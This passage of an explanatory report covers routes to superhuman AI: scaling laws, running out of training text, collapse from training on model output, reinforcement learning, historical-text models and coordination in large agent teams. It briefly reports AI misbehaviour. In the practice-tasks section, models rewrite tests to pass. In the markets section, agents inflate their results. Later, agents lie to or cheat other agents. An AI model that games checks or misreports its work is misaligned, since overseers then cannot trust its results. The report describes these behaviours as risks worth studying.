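| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.955 | 0.138 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.878 | 0.061 |

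Each row takes a hundred times as much compute as the one above it and removes 56% of the remaining avoidable loss. The first step lowers the loss by 0.40, the next by 0.18 and the last by 0.08. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the avoidable loss falls by about a third a year.

The formula also shows why developers worry about running out of text. With only 2 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.883, slightly worse than that of the trillion-parameter model in the last row.

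### From lower loss to new abilities

Nobody knows in general how much a given drop in loss will improve a model's abilities. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such tasks. At 90% per step it finishes 12%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. If we count only finished tasks, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though accuracy per step improved steadily. Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least some apparent leaps in AI ability come from this choice of score.

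"What comes after AGI?" also discusses the argument that intelligence is mostly search, so that more compute means more intelligence. But checking every option soon becomes impractical. A salesman visiting 20 cities can choose among about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and a 21st city multiplies that number by 20, so ten times the compute wouldn't be enough to add one more city. Route planners and chess engines therefore rely on shortcuts. In practice, gains come from compute together with better ways of using it, so the scaling path is hard to separate from progress in algorithms.

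### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until a few years ago, developers mainly scaled pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. They now also scale two other things.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, if the model tries a mathematics problem 100 times and gets five answers right, training strengthens whatever it did in those five attempts. Genewein and colleagues report that, over the past year, the training stages after pretraining have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, and then more. Many of these stages consist of artificial tasks for reinforcement learning.

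Returns diminish here too. In 2025, Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure them and found S-shaped curves, in which performance climbs and then levels off at a ceiling. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner.

Test-time compute is the extra compute that a model spends reasoning before it answers. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and choose the best. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But when the chance per attempt is one in a million, ten attempts raise it to only about one in 100,000. Without a way to recognise a correct answer, the model may produce one but choose a different answer.

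By 2026, reasoning at length had become standard in the leading models. It adds to the cost of every answer, especially in larger models, so Genewein and colleagues think model sizes may grow more slowly than before.

### How long human text will last

The best-known estimate of the supply is by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later updated with figures from 2024. It compares the stock of public human text with what developers use:

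- Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages, with an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. That makes roughly 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
- Much of this is spam, duplicates or poor writing. Villalobos and colleagues think that 10% to 40% of the text left after removing duplicates is good enough.
- A model can learn from the same text more than once, though each repetition teaches it less. They count this as multiplying the stock by up to five.
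- After these adjustments, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens.
- The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year.

At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens grows to 400 trillion in a little over four years. The full model gives a median date of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032.

Developers may run out of text sooner because they often use more than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule ignores the cost of running the model after training. Extra training text can reduce that cost by making a smaller model good enough. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on almost a hundred times as much text as the rule recommends. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if the largest models used five times the recommended amount, the text would run out about a year earlier.

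Other human sources would not add much time. Private messages and social media posts might delay the date by a year and a half, but using them would be a serious breach of privacy. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

A newer analysis by Epoch AI finds enough public human-written text to continue scaling until at least 2027 and considers a shortage surmountable. Villalobos and several coauthors also work at Epoch AI, so this isn't an independent check. The more important change is that the newer argument relies on the success of reasoning models as evidence that AI-generated text is useful.

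Epoch AI expects training runs of 10²⁹ operations by 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would need about 580 trillion tokens, more than the effective stock. If half of the compute went into reinforcement learning, pretraining would need about 410 trillion tokens, almost exactly the stock. The shift towards reinforcement learning therefore postpones the shortage only slightly.

Running out of text would also matter less if little remained to learn from it. In Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model trained on 400 trillion tokens with the recommended 20 trillion parameters has an avoidable loss of 0.02. The standard error of E, the unavoidable loss, is 0.03, so the formula is too imprecise to show whether the model could still improve. A model with a tiny average loss could still fail in important ways, because most tokens in a proof are routine and one wrong step invalidates it.

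### Models trained on their own output

AI companies already produce text on the scale of the web. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. A model trained on such text may copy its predecessor's mistakes and add its own.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new texts, trained the next model on those and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, one passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

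When each model is trained on text generated by the previous one, rare topics disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions badgers, and a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If it generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions badgers. The successor then has no information about badgers, so its own text won't include any for the next model to learn from. Common topics survive, so the text becomes more uniform with each generation.

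Shumailov's models degraded much less when each generation kept 10% of the original human text. In the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a simple statistical model to show why keeping old data helps. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the model's error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times the first generation's error. If new data is added to the old, the error after ten generations is about 1.55 times the first generation's (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100), and it never exceeds 1.65 times.

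Mixing only limits the damage, but filtering can teach a model something new because the filter adds information. If a model solves 5% of a set of problems and a program keeps only the correct solutions, the next model learns from text that is better than the first model's average output. Singh and colleagues got clear gains this way in mathematics and programming in 2023, but Villalobos and colleagues note that repeating the process can bring diminishing or even negative returns. One likely reason is that the correct solutions come mostly from problems the model already solves easily.

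The collapse experiments removed the human text and used no filter, so they are a poor guide to what a careful developer would face, since a company can keep its old archives and discard bad output. They are more relevant to future text collections from the web, which will contain AI writing that nobody has labelled or checked.

### Practice tasks in place of text

Genewein and colleagues expect compute to supply much of the missing data, and describe several ways in which it could:

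- A model spends extra compute on an answer, and its successor learns to give the improved answer directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improved in a similar way through games against itself.
- A simulator provides situations to learn from. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent trained in a huge number of automatically generated game worlds, with simple rules and other agents to deal with.
- Users' conversations and agents' work show where a model fails, which is where new data is most useful.
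- A program creates tasks that it can also grade. It might insert a fault into working software, ask the model to repair it and run the software's tests on the result.

Graded tasks have worked best where answers are easy to check. The report's examples from 2026 include a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem about the limits of quantum computers. Human texts contained no such proof for AI to copy. In mathematics at least, a limited supply of human solutions hasn't kept AI at the human level.

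Earlier evidence was less encouraging. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both were given hundreds. This suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The 2026 results show that this isn't a general limit on AI, but they don't show how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning rather than from better pretraining or longer searches.

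Practice tasks also provide little information for the computation they use. In pretraining, a 50,000-token passage gives the model 50,000 predictions to correct. An agent may write 50,000 tokens while repairing a program and receive only one pass-or-fail result. Generating that attempt takes about 10¹⁶ operations for a model with 100 billion parameters.

The grader matters even more, because if it only runs a program's tests, a model can score well by changing the tests, and training then reinforces the cheating. There is no such test for a legal strategy or a history book, and Villalobos and colleagues considered it unclear whether success with checkable tasks would carry over to that kind of work. Simulators have a similar weakness. An agent that practises chemistry in a simulator that doesn't model explosions won't learn to avoid them. Genewein and colleagues say that current models still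 struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments, citing two studies from 2025.

### Comparing models across benchmarks

It is hard to measure how much all this scaling has achieved, because models soon reach the top of any fixed benchmark. "Benchmark stitching", the method behind the 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms improve sixfold a year, joins many benchmarks into one scale. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, and the expected score is:

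score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose all slopes are 1. Model A scores 50% on an algebra test. Model B scores 88% on the same test, so it is 2 points above A. B also scores 50% on a harder geometry test. Model C takes only the geometry test and scores 88%, so it is 2 points above B and 4 above A, even though A and C have never taken the same test. The scale also predicts that A would score 12% on geometry.

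Epoch AI maintains an index based on this method and found that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Genewein and colleagues cite similar evidence from the *International AI Safety Report*, which found faster improvement on many benchmarks in recent years.

This is good evidence that progress sped up, but the size of the speed-up depends on the scale used to measure it. A step from 10 to 12 points may not be as large in practical terms as a step from 2 to 4. Returns to compute may also still be diminishing, since developers were using far more compute each year. If reinforcement learning and longer reasoning caused the speed-up, progress could slow again once spending on them can no longer grow faster than other spending.

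### Whether scaling can be sustained

Genewein and colleagues suggest that the central question may be whether scaling can continue long enough, rather than whether it would be sufficient for ASI. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of very fast AGI systems wouldn't amount to ASI, though poor coordination or shared blind spots could hold such a group back. This path requires sustained growth in any case, and past data can help forecast it.

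They think a data shortage would slow progress but not stop it, provided developers can produce new data as fast as they add compute. By a rough calculation, a model with 100 billion parameters could write 400 trillion tokens, as much as the effective stock of human text, with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than a thousandth of the compute in a training run of 10²⁹ operations. If the model had to write 100 tokens of reasoning and rejected attempts for every token worth keeping, the share would rise to 8%. For a model with a trillion parameters, it would be 80%, not counting the compute needed to check the results. The harder it is to produce good data, the more scaling depends on continued growth in spending, chips and electricity.

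## Second path: new kinds of AI

A shortage of good data would limit an AI less if it learned more from each token. This improvement might come from a new technology, which Genewein's essay discusses under the heading "Technological paradigm shifts". The longer report distinguishes between extending today's method and replacing it.

Today's method combines pretraining on human text, further training on good answers and graded tasks, and extra reasoning before each answer. Once training ends, the model's parameters stay fixed, though it can still look up documents or use tools. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI researchers broadly agree that this method isn't yet enough for human-level AGI, and many are working on the missing parts.

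### How far prediction could go

Predicting a text well amounts to compressing it. If a model assigns the next symbol probability p, a computer can store that symbol in log₂(1/p) bits. A symbol with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.015 bits.

Suppose the text is a table of Mars's position each night for a century. A file could list all 36,500 positions, or it could contain the laws of motion and a starting point, from which a program could calculate them. The second file is much shorter, so a model that compressed the table as far as possible would have to contain something equivalent to those laws, even though its only task was to predict the next entry.

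Genewein and colleagues think today's method could make AI much more capable because they cite theoretical work suggesting that ordinary training could approach AIXI's ideal predictor. Other work they cite suggests that this predictor could also do most of what AIXI uses planning for.

The argument assumes that a network can represent the right program and that training can find it. The theory describes the best possible compressor but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. For more than a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well by describing their paths with small circles moving along larger ones. A network might learn similar rules, which would work for the planets in its training data but be useless for a new comet or a falling apple.

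### What current models do badly

A model's parameters stay fixed, so an agent that works out on Monday how a company files its invoices has to reread its notes on Tuesday. Retraining it on the new material can damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Keeping everything in the input takes much more computation as the input grows, since a standard Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. An input of 10,000 tokens needs about 50 million comparisons, while one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion, which is 10,000 times as many for an input 100 times longer.

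Newer architectures such as Mamba carry forward a summary of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the summary may lose a detail that matters later. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed Zuzanna Stamirowska, the head of Pathway, which is developing models that learn from experience and reason without putting the intermediate steps into words. The interview shows commercial interest in replacing the Transformer, but a company's description of its own product is weak evidence that the replacement works.

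Agents also need to predict what will happen around them. A robot reaching for a cup should predict that the cup will fall if pushed off the table. AI researchers call a system that makes such predictions a world model. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* that a growing number of AI entrepreneurs are working on world models. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to start a company in this area, wants an agent to be able "to predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, emphasises space and time, such as how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force. Both have a business interest in the claim that text isn't enough. Genewein and colleagues also consider world models important for AGI, but leave open whether developers must build them in or they could emerge from training.

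A less obvious problem with learning to make decisions from records of other people's decisions is that a model can mistake its own actions for evidence. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics only when a test finds bacteria, but the test doesn't appear in the records. Every patient in the records who received antibiotics had a bacterial infection. A model that imitates the doctor can't see the test, so it prescribes antibiotics to some patients more or less at random. It may then treat its own prescription as evidence that the patient has a bacterial infection. Genewein and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. A model that acted for itself and saw the results could learn that its prescriptions aren't evidence of infection.

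Current models also need a great deal of data. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day for 50 years, would read about 2 billion words. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens uses thousands of times as much text. Less data can still produce a usable model. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens, almost twenty lifetimes of reading, and found that it understood language reasonably well.

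### Extending the method or replacing it

Genewein and colleagues count a change as an evolution of today's method if a large community is already working on it with leading models. They put continual learning and better memory in this category, and they expect AGI to require some such changes. A paradigm shift would be a completely new architecture or way of training. Their examples include analog computing, chips that use pulses as neurons do, and training by reinforcement learning from the start.

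The boundary is vague, and the report puts world models on both sides of it. Faster, Please! quoted Demis Hassabis as saying in January 2026 that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His examples included continual learning and better memory, which the report treats as evolution.

A more practical dividing line is whether developers can keep training models on huge datasets gathered in advance. Genewein and colleagues list several faults that might prevent this. For example, text datasets don't record how certain each statement is, so a model may learn to present guesses as facts. Newer models have improved on all of these faults, but nobody knows whether further extensions will be enough. The hardest fault to judge is a possible inability to form new concepts.

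### Lerchner's argument for an abstraction barrier

The report bases the abstraction barrier on the work of one of its authors. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argued that AI can simulate consciousness but not have it. The argument, with the step that the report adds, runs as follows:

1. Physical processes are continuous and contain no symbols. A wire has a voltage, but nothing in the wire makes that voltage a 0 or a 1.
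2. Symbols exist only once a "mapmaker" has divided the continuous range into a finite set of meaningful states, for instance by counting every voltage above a certain level as 1.
3. The mapmaker has to be an active agent that experiences the world.
4. Computation works with symbols, so it depends on a mapmaker and can't produce one. Experience must come before computation.
5. To discover a basic new concept is to draw a new map between the physical world and symbols. Computation alone therefore can't do it. This is the report's step from consciousness to concepts.

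A simple circuit supports the second premise. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high means 1, the circuit computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are. If high means 0, the same circuit computes "or", so its physics alone doesn't determine which function it computes.

The third premise is much easier to doubt. Evolution gave bacteria receptors that separate food from poison, dividing a continuous chemical world into useful categories. Natural selection experiences nothing, and it is far from obvious that bacteria do. Lerchner could reply that a bacterium has a stake in its own survival that a computer lacks, but then his argument would depend on life rather than experience.

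Published replies are divided. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts the whole argument and adds three conditions that a mapmaker must meet. *Computation Enables Action*, a reply on LessWrong, finds it absurd to call machine consciousness impossible and sees nothing magical in biological brains. Lerchner says the argument doesn't reflect Google DeepMind's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

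A weaker form of the barrier doesn't involve consciousness. A model trained mostly on human concepts may get very good at combining them but never learn to make its own. It would then outdo people only in speed and memory. This is a claim about training, so experiments can test it. Genewein and colleagues add that even if the barrier held for every individual model, large groups of models might still reach ASI.

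### From pre-Newtonian texts to relativity

To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual number of tokens, but from texts whose scientific knowledge all predates Isaac Newton, who published his theory of gravity in 1687. They think it "highly improbable" that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. It would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

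The much smaller step to Newton's theory shows what the model would have to do. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, and it circles the Earth every 27.3 days. From these figures and the Earth's radius, one can calculate that the Moon accelerates towards the Earth at 0.0027 metres per second squared. A falling apple accelerates at 9.8, about 3,600 times as much. Since 3,600 is 60², gravity seems to weaken with the square of the distance.

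Astronomers had good values for all these quantities by the 1670s, so a model trained on their books could do the arithmetic. The harder part is recognizing that the Moon and the apple fall in the same way, which is the reason to compare the two numbers.

General relativity is a much bigger step. Physicists took 228 years to get there from Newton's theory, and they needed new measurements as well as new concepts. For example, no astronomer reported until 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. A human scholar with the same texts as the pre-Newtonian model would almost certainly fail too, so if the model failed, nobody could tell whether it was unable to form concepts or lacked the evidence.

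Hassabis has proposed a fairer test, which the report also quotes. An AI would get the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and have to come up with general relativity. In 2025, Hassabis thought current systems clearly couldn't do this.

### Models trained only on old texts

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that later knowledge still influences a modern model's answers when it is asked to forget everything after 1900. Several developers have therefore trained models from scratch on historical text.

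| Model | Latest text (intended) | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1899 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 7 |
| GPT-1905 | 1904 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | 12 |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | about 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 7 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 |

GPT-1900 comes closest to the report's thought experiment. Its developer, Michael Hla, wanted to know whether it could rediscover modern physics, as AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* explains. Hla used reinforcement learning to train it on observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model had to reason about why the old theory failed. One version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, according to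 its description, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, and a later version did better.

This is weak evidence that the model discovered anything. The standard GPT-1900's training data included some text from after 1900, as Hla acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a cleaner version. The training questions also gave away a lot. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations and didn't know which would overturn their theories, whereas Hla could choose the ones that did.

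*GPT-1905* might allow a better test. Its training data covers Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Lorentz already had much of the mathematics, and Einstein gave it a new meaning by changing the concept of time. If a model made that change without hints, it would be hard to dismiss the result as recombination.

The developers of talkie, the largest of the four models, tried to exclude everything after 1930. *Introducing talkie* reports that their filters were imperfect and that the model knows some details of the Second World War. The team used conventional software to read the scanned pages, because modern AI readers can insert present-day facts into old documents. They call talkie the largest "vintage" model they know of and plan to train much larger ones. The software developer Simon Willison notes that one of their aims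 is to find out whether such models can come up with inventions that date from after their cutoff.

All these models may be too small to test the barrier. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula implies that even an infinitely large model trained on 22 billion tokens would have an avoidable loss of 0.34. The loss is slightly lower, at 0.31, for an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. The comparison is rough because the formula comes from modern text, but it suggests that GPT-1900 would be weak at any kind of reasoning. The problem would be worse for a pre-Newtonian model, since far less text survives from before 1687.

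Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, found a similar weakness when they tested how well models represent the years 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when they had to assign probabilities to given answers, but they weren't competitive with commercial models when they had to write their own. A historical model might therefore recognise a good new theory without being able to write it down. Success in a clean experiment would be strong evidence against the barrier, but failure at this size would be only weak evidence for it.

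### Whether the proofs of 2026 contain new concepts

Genewein and colleagues use three levels of creativity from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing framework, as AlphaGo did with move 37, which surprised expert Go players. Transformative creativity produces a new framework, as quantum theory did. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far, including new theorems, mostly on the first two levels.

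Three results from late 2026 challenge this judgement. One concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two tables of n rows and n columns. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible method takes about n^2.25 steps, as Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For tables of 1,000 rows, that is roughly 6 million steps instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors.

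Finding a faster method is a good example of exploration, because people had already defined what counts as a method. The proof that nothing faster exists is more surprising, because many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2 and earlier proofs of this kind hadn't ruled that out. The AI's result contradicted expert opinion and was correct, so training on human writing doesn't confine a model to what people believe.

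An operator is a rule that moves all the points of a space in a regular way. When a globe turns, for example, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem is whether every operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space leaves some smaller part of it unchanged in this sense. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper with an AI-built operator that doesn't, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. People had built such operators for other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1980s. The AI-built operator is therefore a new example of a familiar kind of object, which fits Boden's exploratory level.

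The third result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Here too, people had posed the question and defined its terms.

However, a question's age doesn't show that its answer only recombines old ideas. Mathematicians had long looked for a general formula for equations of the fifth degree. Around 1830, Évariste Galois worked out which equations have such a formula by studying the symmetries among their solutions. This led to the new concept of a group, which later became basic to much of mathematics and physics. A better sign of a new concept would be mathematicians using a definition from an AI's proof to solve unrelated problems.

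The three results make it hard to argue that AI is superhuman only in speed and memory, because experts had worked on these questions for decades without settling them. The results are weaker evidence about the report's exact hypothesis, which concerns concepts drawn from raw observations. Mathematical objects are symbols from the start, so an AI can skip the step from the physical world to symbols, which Lerchner considers decisive.

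### Why new physics has to wait for experiments

An AI might propose new laws of physics at digital speed, but it would then have to wait for experiments to test them in real time. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Embodied Bottleneck". Formal proofs avoid it because a computer can check them as soon as they are written. If progress towards ASI depended on new physical concepts, it could proceed only as fast as experimental science.

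General relativity shows that the wait for evidence can vary. Einstein could check the theory at once against Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had already measured its unexplained shift of about 43 arcseconds per century. The theory also predicted that the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian value. Astronomers needed a total eclipse to measure that, and got their result in 1919, four years after Einstein finished the theory. Physicists did not directly detect gravitational waves, another of its predictions, until 2015. A faster thinker could not have shortened these waits much, except by designing better instruments.

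An AI could make a lot of progress in fields that already have large archives of unexplained data, such as astronomy or genetics, but it would make less where the decisive measurement requires an instrument that hasn't been built yet.

### Why nobody can predict the next method

Genewein and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to predict a true paradigm shift or its effects. Researchers can extend the smooth curves of the scaling path, but a new method has no curve until someone invents it. Anyone who could describe the method in enough detail to forecast its performance would already have invented most of it.

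There have been too few past shifts to tell how often they happen. If they happen at random and once every 20 years on average, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 22%. If they average one every five years, it is 63%. AI that helps with research could also change the rate.

People may also fail to recognise a better method when it appears. If a new method's advantage over the Transformer grew with scale, as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, the new method might look no better in a small trial. A laboratory would have to spend a lot to discover the advantage, while spending the same money on a larger Transformer would bring a fairly predictable gain. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect paradigm shifts to come mainly when today's method stops improving.

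## Third path: large groups of AI agents

On Genewein's third path, which the essay discusses under "Improving agent coordination", many agents at about the human level work together so well that the group becomes superhuman. Anyone with enough chips can run more copies of an existing model, whereas a new training method may take decades to appear. The longer report gives the details and compares such a group to a research institute, which can solve problems that span several fields even though no single member knows enough to solve them.

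### How a group can outdo its members

Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and diversity.

Agents working in parallel can handle problems that are too large for one agent. Suppose a question about battery materials requires reading 10,000 papers, and each agent can hold only 100 in its working memory. A hundred agents can divide up the papers and pass on the few findings that matter.

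Diversity helps because people with different training make different mistakes. Suppose 101 agents each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the group goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

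Today's groups of AI agents benefit mostly from working in parallel. Their "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions, and the report leaves open how much such copies can gain from one another. If true specialists were more efficient, the savings could be used for more of them. That feedback loop belongs to the fourth path.

AI groups also benefit from fast communication and perfect copying, two general advantages of digital intelligence. In an example from the website i-scoop, 1,000 AGI instances become 100 million in five years if their number grows tenfold a year.

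### Groups with beliefs of their own

The report draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that an organisation can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. A fully automated corporation might be a "group agent" in this sense.

This can happen, for example, when three agents vote on whether a bridge is safe. The bridge is safe if both its deck and its foundations are sound.

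| | Deck sound? | Foundations sound? | Bridge safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The group therefore needs a rule, such as voting only on the deck and the foundations and using those votes to decide whether the bridge is safe. With this rule, the group would declare the bridge safe, although two of its three members think it isn't. Predicting what such a group will do requires knowing its rules as well as its members.

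### Central direction and markets

Human organisations need layers of management because nobody can listen to everyone. If 10,000 employees each wrote a 225-word report every day, a director reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to finish one day's reports. An AI director could read them all at once, so Genewein and colleagues think AI groups could work with far fewer layers. Central direction should be easiest when the agents are copies of one model with the same goal, but a single bad decision at the top can mislead the whole group.

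In a market, agents coordinate through prices. Suppose three agents want the same hour on a supercomputer. The hour would save a drug-designing agent 20 hours of work, a flood-forecasting agent 5 and a software-testing agent 2. If each bids what the hour is worth to it, the drug designer wins, and nobody has to understand all three projects. On a large scale, the report suggests, such "virtual agent economies" might solve problems in ways that no participant understands. But agents that earn money for results that look impressive have a reason to make their results look better than they are.

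According to the report, neither form is likely to win everywhere. The open questions are which will arise in which situations and how designers can influence this. Both forms have weaknesses. A false claim can spread because each agent trusts the others that have already accepted it, and a compromised agent can tell different lies to different agents. Agents may also cheat, as some did in a simulated mathematics conference.

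### What a scaling law for groups would relate

A multi-agent scaling law would predict a group's performance from its size, the amount of communication between its members and the compute available to them. It would also have to account for the type of problem and how the group is organised. In its simplest form, it might be:

output = A × n^b

Here A is the output of one agent and n is the number of agents. If b is 1, twice as many agents do twice as much. If b is above 1, the group achieves more than its members could separately, which Genewein and colleagues consider possible. 新智元 reports values of b from 0.48 to 0.68 for today's teams, which means that doubling a team's output takes 2.8 to 4.2 times as many agents. If the law held at that scale, matching 10,000 agents working separately would take a team of about 760,000 at a b of 0.68 and over 200 million at 0.48.

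A group of agents can produce more output per hour than a single agent without being more efficient or able to do anything the single agent couldn't. If one agent takes 100 hours to do a job and ten agents take 20 hours, the team is five times as fast but uses 200 agent-hours, so it costs twice as much. The report cites studies of how groups trade time against total tokens, and how this depends on the problem and the group's organisation, including Toby Ord's *Swarm scaling* (2026) and Qi and colleagues' *Economy of minds* (2026).

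Coordination costs explain why b can be so low. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours of work, which the agents can split evenly, but each agent must also spend six minutes (0.1 hours) with every other agent. The time to finish is:

hours = 1,000/n + 0.1 × (n − 1)

The table compares this with two other ways of organising the same job. In the layered group, ten agents report to each manager, and each layer adds one hour. In the directed group, a single fast AI deals with the agents one at a time, spending 3.6 seconds on each.

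| Agents | Everyone talks to everyone | Layers of managers | One fast director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 hours | 101 hours | 100 hours |
| 100 | 20 hours | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 101 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 10,000 | 1,000 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours |

In this example, 100 agents is the best size when every agent talks to every other. A thousand agents take as long as ten and cost a hundred times as much to run. A fast director raises the best size to 1,000, but larger groups slow down because agents have to wait for the director's attention. Layers of managers work best for very large groups, though the example ignores the cost of running the managers and the detail lost each time one summarises.

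Steps that have to happen in order also limit how much a team can speed up a job. If they make up 5% of the work, no team can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one agent.

### Experiments with agent teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving them the same tools and token budget. The study tested 180 combinations of model, task and organisation.

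The results depended strongly on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a company's accounts at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams helped little or made results worse once a single agent could succeed about 45% of the time. Communication also grew faster than team size, so with more than three or four members, each agent had too few tokens left for its own reasoning.

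Much larger groups can help if the budget grows with them. In 2024, Qian and colleagues connected more than a thousand agents in networks where each improved on the work of earlier ones. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising and then levelling off. *Large Language Monkeys*, published the same year by Brown and colleagues, measured the value of many independent attempts. One model repaired 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts, it found a working repair for 56%. The software's own tests could identify the working repairs. On problems without such a check, methods for choosing among the attempts stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

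Comparisons that don't give each system the same amount of compute can make teams of agents look better than they are. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several assistants did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own research test. But these multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and on a web-search benchmark the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. A single agent might have closed part of the gap by reasoning for longer.

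All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may coordinate better, so that returns start to fall only at larger team sizes. But they may also do more alone, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that working in teams would then help less.

### Two very long proofs

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher's direction, as the company explained in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

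A month later, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of an even longer proof, which shows that mathematicians' list of the finite simple groups is complete. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, and dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, converted it in 24 days. A team led by Georges Gonthier had earlier spent six years converting the 255-page proof of one ingredient, the odd-order theorem.

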